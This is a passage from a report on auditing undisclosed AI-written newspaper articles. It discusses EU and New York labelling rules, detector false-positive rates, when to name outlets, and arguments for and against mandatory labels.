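"Public interest" covers politics, courts, health, consumer safety and any cultural or economic development that might be debated publicly, whether local or national. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease. Opinion pieces count too, because the rule covers text that communicates opinions as well as facts. Advertisements mostly don't count, and it is unclear whether routine sports match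 reports do.

Readers must be able to see the label without special tools by the time they first encounter the text, so a machine-readable mark or a line in the terms of use does not meet the rule. An audit of European outlets should split the code "on the article" into "above the story" and "at the foot of the story". A note above the story would meet the rule, but one at the foot might not, because readers can easily miss it.

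An audit of published text can't show whether an editor reviewed it. Suppose a model writes two stories about council meetings. At one paper, an editor calls the council, checks every figure and finds nothing to change. At the other, the software publishes the story automatically. A detector gives both stories the same score and neither has a label, but only the second breaks the rule. If an audit finds 90 unlabelled AI-written articles on public matters, anywhere from none to all 90 could be breaches. Newsroom records showing that editors had properly reviewed 70 of them would cut the maximum to 20.

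Published articles can still offer clues about whether editors reviewed them. An invented quotation shows that any fact-checking failed, although careful editors also miss errors. The number of articles can be stronger evidence. If one person had reviewed all 52 articles that appeared under a single Quartz byline on 8 October, they would have had about nine minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Other editors may have helped, so the figure is a reason to question the publisher but isn't enough to support a finding against it.

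Editorial responsibility is easier to check. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of whoever holds it to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal notice, so coders can record whether a site gives them. A site that names nobody and publishes an unlabelled AI-written story about a public matter is a strong candidate for investigation. Many French content farms may fit this description. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the 15,000 farms that Jean-Marc Manach has found, so a regulator could start with the operators.

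Regulators can ask outlets for information that auditors can't get. The voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, affects how much regulators ask. Signatories agree to place a label or an optional EU icon where readers will notice it at once. If the Commission and the member states' AI Board judge the code adequate, authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep to it. Outlets that don't sign should expect more detailed questions. News organisations that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures for the exemption (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

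This design makes it harder to test whether the law works. An outlet can comply by starting to check its AI drafts properly, without labeling any of them. The share of undisclosed AI use would then stay the same even though readers were better protected. A European audit should therefore also track false claims in AI-written articles, which ought to fall if editors are checking more.

### New York's bill and other rules

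No American state yet regulates how newsrooms use AI, but New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act on 5 June 2026. The bill would require a conspicuous label at the top of news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI, or a spoken one at the start of audio. The attorney general could seek $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one (BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025)).

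The successive texts of the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) show that legislators removed sections on disclosure to staff, oversight of AI systems and workplace protection, leaving only the labelling duty and its enforcement. Unions had supported a version that required a human employee with editorial control to review anything AI created (WGA East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026)).

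Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, which would take effect 60 days after she signed (Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026)). On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected to its "one-size-fits-all approach" and said it might raise constitutional problems (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She could also sign the FAIR News Act in return for a promise of amendments next year, as she did with at least five of the 61 bills she decided that month (Clark (2026), in *Full list*). If she signs on the last possible day, the act will take effect on 1 March 2027, so an audit team would have one winter wave in which to collect a baseline.

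The New York bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. In the US, a work generated entirely by AI gets no copyright, but a larger human work that includes AI passages can be copyrighted. The exemption could therefore cover many of the articles that Pangram labelled mixed, which made up 3.9 of the 9.1 percentage points in the Maryland total. The 9.1% figure is therefore probably well above the share of articles that would need a label under the bill.

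The European and New York rules differ from each other and from the definition an audit uses. In the cases below, the article has no label, and the outlet itself used the model, except in the case of the press release.

| Article | Audit definition | EU, Article 50(4) | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes a council story, and an editor checks the facts but changes nothing | Undisclosed AI use | No label needed if someone holds editorial responsibility | Label probably needed |
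| A model writes a council story, and software publishes it | Undisclosed AI use | Label needed | Label needed |
| A reporter writes most of a story, a model writes two paragraphs, and an editor checks it | Undisclosed AI use | No label needed if someone holds editorial responsibility | Probably exempt |
| A model writes a celebrity story that nobody checks | Undisclosed AI use | Possibly outside the rule | Label needed |
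| A paper reprints a company's AI-written press release | Undisclosed AI use | Duty probably falls on the company | Paper may be liable |

Auditors should publish their total under their own definition and then give a range for each law. They can't tell whether New York's exemption applies, because the published text doesn't show how much a person contributed.

In Congress, Senator Brian Schatz has introduced an AI Labeling Act, but it covers images, video and audio (Maui News' *Schatz introduces AI labeling bill* (2026)), so it would not apply to newspaper text. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures very large platforms may adopt, but has no equivalent for text. A platform that marks or demotes AI-written news would therefore mostly be applying its own policy.

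Press councils mainly rule on complaints about particular articles. Some, such as those in Quebec and Switzerland, have rules on AI. In the EU, such rules now have some legal weight, because the Commission lets outlets use professional standards to help show that their review was adequate. But councils depend on complaints, and most readers can't recognise AI-written news. A council could use an audit to find out how common a practice is among its members before rewriting its code.

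### When to name an outlet or a writer

A simple formula gives the approximate share of a detector's flags that are wrong:

false flags as a share of all flags ≈ false positive rate / share of articles flagged

The table uses two false positive rates. Russell and colleagues cite the first, 0.08%, from Jabarian and Imas's test of Pangram. The second, 0.23%, is the upper end of the range the Maryland team found in its own check on old opinion articles.

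| Group | Share flagged | False flags at 0.08% | False flags at 0.23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily automated paper (invented) | 40% | 0.2% of flags | 0.6% of flags |
| The whole Maryland collection | 9.1% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| News in three leading national papers | 0.71% | 11% | 32% |

Even a 0.9% error rate among flagged articles is too high to justify naming people. It would mean that humans wrote about 150 of the 17,059 flagged articles, and nobody could tell from the scores which ones.

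A small number of flagged articles at a single newspaper can be just as misleading. The Maryland team collected an average of 122 articles from each of 1,528 newspapers. If no newspaper had used AI, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.08% would still have flagged at least one article at about 140 of them. At a rate of 0.23%, about 50 newspapers would have had two or more flagged articles.

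A workable rule is to publish a named outlet's rate only if false flags probably make up no more than one in 20 of its flags. This requires the share flagged to be at least 20 times the cautious estimate of the false positive rate, which here means 4.6%, or six articles in 122. If nobody used AI, the chance that false flags would bring even one of the 1,528 papers to six is below one in a thousand. For outlets below 4.6%, or with fewer than about 100 articles, the audit should report only totals for groups of outlets.

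Under this rule, an audit could name Boone and CherryRoad, whose rates are each over 15%. It would not publish separate rates for the news pages of the three national papers, and their opinion pages, at 4.56% combined, would fall just below the threshold. An accurate report on a paper below the threshold would say that its rate is too low to measure reliably, which does not mean the paper uses no AI.

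The calculation assumes that false flags occur at random, but a newspaper with an unusual style could have many. Before naming an outlet, the team should run the detector on articles the same outlet published before ChatGPT. If it flags those too, the style may be the cause.

An audit needs more than a detector score to conclude that a particular article or writer used AI, even if the score is high and the outlet uses AI heavily. A second detector adds little, because it may make the same mistakes. Better evidence includes an admission, a reporter who denies writing a story published under their name, chatbot instructions left in the text, or quotations that don't appear in the recording of a meeting. In the Futurism investigation that GIJN describes, reporters found fabricated professional credentials and stories with contradictions typical of unedited AI text. The company deleted profiles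 and articles after the reporters contacted it, so an audit team should save every page before asking for comment.

To give a fair right of reply, the audit team should send the outlet and the writer the article, the score, the other evidence and the proposed wording, and allow perhaps ten working days for an answer. The team should ask whether a model wrote any of the text, who reviewed it, and whether a notice appeared somewhere the coders missed. It should publish the answer beside the finding. If the writer denies using AI and the score is the only evidence, as with Jonathan Alpert's *Times* essay, the audit should leave out the writer's name. A freelancer can lose work over a mistaken accusation, and omitting one article barely changes a national total.

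The same rule should apply when a team passes names privately to a regulator, except that a weaker case can be worth passing on. The regulator can ask for records and hear from the outlet before anyone publishes anything. The team should still state how often flags of that kind are wrong.

Russell and colleagues put a disclaimer on the first page of their paper. They make no definitive claims about the authorship of any article and draw no conclusions about the conduct of particular journalists, outlets or companies. They add that their results "should not be interpreted as rankings, qualitative judgments, or accusations of wrongdoing".

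The disclaimer is right about single articles, but it doesn't fit the rest of the paper. The researchers call Boone and Advance "among the heaviest AI adopters", chart owners by their rates, and note the irony of media groups suing AI companies "even as they churn out LLM-generated articles". Readers will treat that as a ranking despite the disclaimer on the first page. A general disclaimer also makes the stronger findings look weaker than they are, since detector error can't explain a rate of 15% across a chain. It would be clearer to state the limits of each finding separately. Chain rates are reliable to within a few points, and the linked example articles are illustrations that may include mistakes.

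### The dispute over mandatory labels

Supporters of compulsory labels appeal to what readers want. In the Pew survey, three-quarters of Americans considered it important to know whether AI wrote a text. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) argues that readers deserve to be able to trust what its members produce, and Patricia Fahy, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, presents it as a way to protect trust in reporting (Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026)). Jon Schleuss, president of the national NewsGuild, adds that newsrooms can change their own guidelines at will and that the guidelines aren't enforceable. In the Maryland check, at least five of the 12 outlets whose policies allow AI under conditions ran a flagged article without a notice, which supports his point.

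Opponents doubt that labels will produce trust. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, notes that 57% of Americans have low confidence that journalists will act in the public's interest, and suspects that this distrust predates generative AI and has deeper causes.

Experiments mostly support the sceptics. In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans real AI-generated news articles with and without a label. On average, people trusted the labelled articles less, though they did not rate them as less accurate or fair. Trust fell most among people who trusted the news more to begin with and knew more about journalism, presumably the readers newspapers most want to keep. In two later experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that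 labelling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling them "false".

Supporters of compulsory labels can reply that lower trust is sometimes correct. In the Maryland fact-check, 41% of articles labelled AI-generated contained a false claim, compared with 5% of those labelled human, so it is sensible for readers to be more careful when they see a label. But an outlet whose AI-assisted story is accurate still loses trust by labelling it, while a competitor that doesn't disclose its AI use avoids that loss. A compulsory label removes this unfairness only if outlets that don't disclose expect to be caught, so the case for a mandate depends partly on whether anyone can measure compliance.

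The wording of labels may matter as much as whether the law requires them. Toff and Simon found that listing an article's sources largely cancelled the loss of trust caused by an AI label. Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to readers' assumption that a labelled headline involved no human work. A notice such as "AI drafted this report from the council's minutes, and our editor checked it" addresses both points. In Europe, checked text needs no label, so a bare label should gradually come to mean that nobody checked the text, and distrust would then be reasonable. However, European readers who take a missing label to mean that a person wrote the story will often be wrong.

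Spence Purnell argues in the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) that local outlets, unlike national ones, can't absorb the legal work, so small papers will label everything defensively or give up tools that help them cover council meetings. The fines would also burden them. If a court treated each article as a separate offence, 20 unlabelled stories would cost $96,000.

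Supporters can point out that adding a line of text takes little work and that most small papers would rarely need to do it. The Maryland software collected about nine articles a week from the average paper. At the median rate of 2.9%, that is roughly one flagged article a month. The bill would put the most burden on papers that automate heavily, which are the papers it targets.

The New York State Broadcasters Association raises a better objection, that a station could be liable for a national or international story from an outside source even if the story was accurate and the station didn't know AI had written it. Pangram found AI text in almost half of the English-language press releases on one large distributor in June 2026, so small papers that reprint them would face this risk often. Legislators could remove most of this risk by limiting liability to AI use that the outlet knew about,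 but that would also give outlets a reason not to ask whether AI wrote the copy they receive.

Press freedom is the hardest issue in the United States. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill would force a news organisation to adopt the government's preferred message. He thinks singling out one technology takes sides in a public controversy. He also worries that a court could issue an injunction to stop an outlet publishing material the court considered non-compliant, and that a hostile official could exploit that power. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the need is compelling and the law is narrowly drawn.

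Supporters of required labels can answer that a label states a fact about how a story was produced without changing the story, and that New York already requires one for synthetic performers in advertisements. Rottman responds that American law protects advertising much less than editorial work. He doesn't oppose all rules for AI in newsrooms, and says union contracts have produced the strongest safeguards so far.

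Audit findings could help either side in court. Evidence of widespread undisclosed AI text with frequent errors would support the state's claim that the law is needed. Evidence that most newspapers use little AI, or that voluntary notices are spreading, would help a challenger argue that the law is too broad or unnecessary.

Both sides agree that "substantially" is vague. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who sympathises with calls for regulation, doubts that editors or officials could tell when an article meets that standard. Auditors could test this before a law passes by giving a group of editors 100 articles with known production histories, asking which ones need a label under the draft wording, and measuring their agreement. If trained people using the same definition reach an alpha of only 0.4, the legislature should rewrite it, perhaps by adding a minimum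 passage length like the 50 words that coders can use.

The European exemption for reviewed text answers part of the press-freedom objection, because an outlet that edits its text properly doesn't have to label it. But a regulator who suspects a breach has to ask how a newsroom checked a story, which journalists may find more intrusive than a label. New York's version has a similar problem, since an official would have to ask how much of an article a person wrote.

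### A report modelled on election missions

Election missions have a useful way of presenting contested findings. Election Observation and Democracy Support tells EU missions to set clear benchmarks for their conclusions and to distinguish between assessing a practice against an established standard and merely describing it. Where no binding rule exists, a mission can describe a practice or compare it with good practice, but it can't report a violation.

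An audit can present each main result in five parts: finding, benchmark, evidence, recommendation and follow-up. The first example below uses the Maryland disclosure check, and the second is invented.

| Part | American newspapers | A European newspaper group |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 193 of 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper, had no AI notice from the author | 60 of 80 AI-written stories on public matters had no label |
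| Benchmark | The outlets' own policies, where they exist. No labelling law applied, so this is a description | Article 50(4), and the code of practice if the group has signed it |
| Evidence | Saved pages, the detector's version, agreement between coders, and a range of 93.0% to 98.3% | The same, plus the group's account of who reviewed the 60 stories |
| Recommendation | Owners should put a notice on every story they automate | The group should label unreviewed stories, and the regulator should ask for the review records |
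| Follow-up | Check about 230 flagged articles a year later | Check the same titles after six months |

The benchmark should come first because it determines what evidence the finding needs. The 60 unlabelled European stories are breaches only if they were not reviewed, so the report can't call them breaches until someone has checked the review records.

Each recommendation should specify who has to act and a change that a later wave can check. For example, "Advance should put its AI notice at the top of each weather report by June" is better than "Newspapers should be more transparent." Recommendations should also stay within the evidence. The Maryland figures justify asking owners for notices, but a call for a New York-style law also depends on judgements about press freedom that no audit can measure. A team that wants to make that call should publish it separately as its own opinion.

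Follow-up is the part most likely to lapse once news coverage of an audit ends. The EU sends missions back between elections to check which recommendations the authorities have carried out. An audit team can publish a similar list with every wave, marking each recommendation as done, partly done, refused or unanswered, and quoting any reason the outlet gave. Progress may be slow, as the Global Media Monitoring Project's nine-point gain in 30 years suggests, so the first list should give a date for the second.
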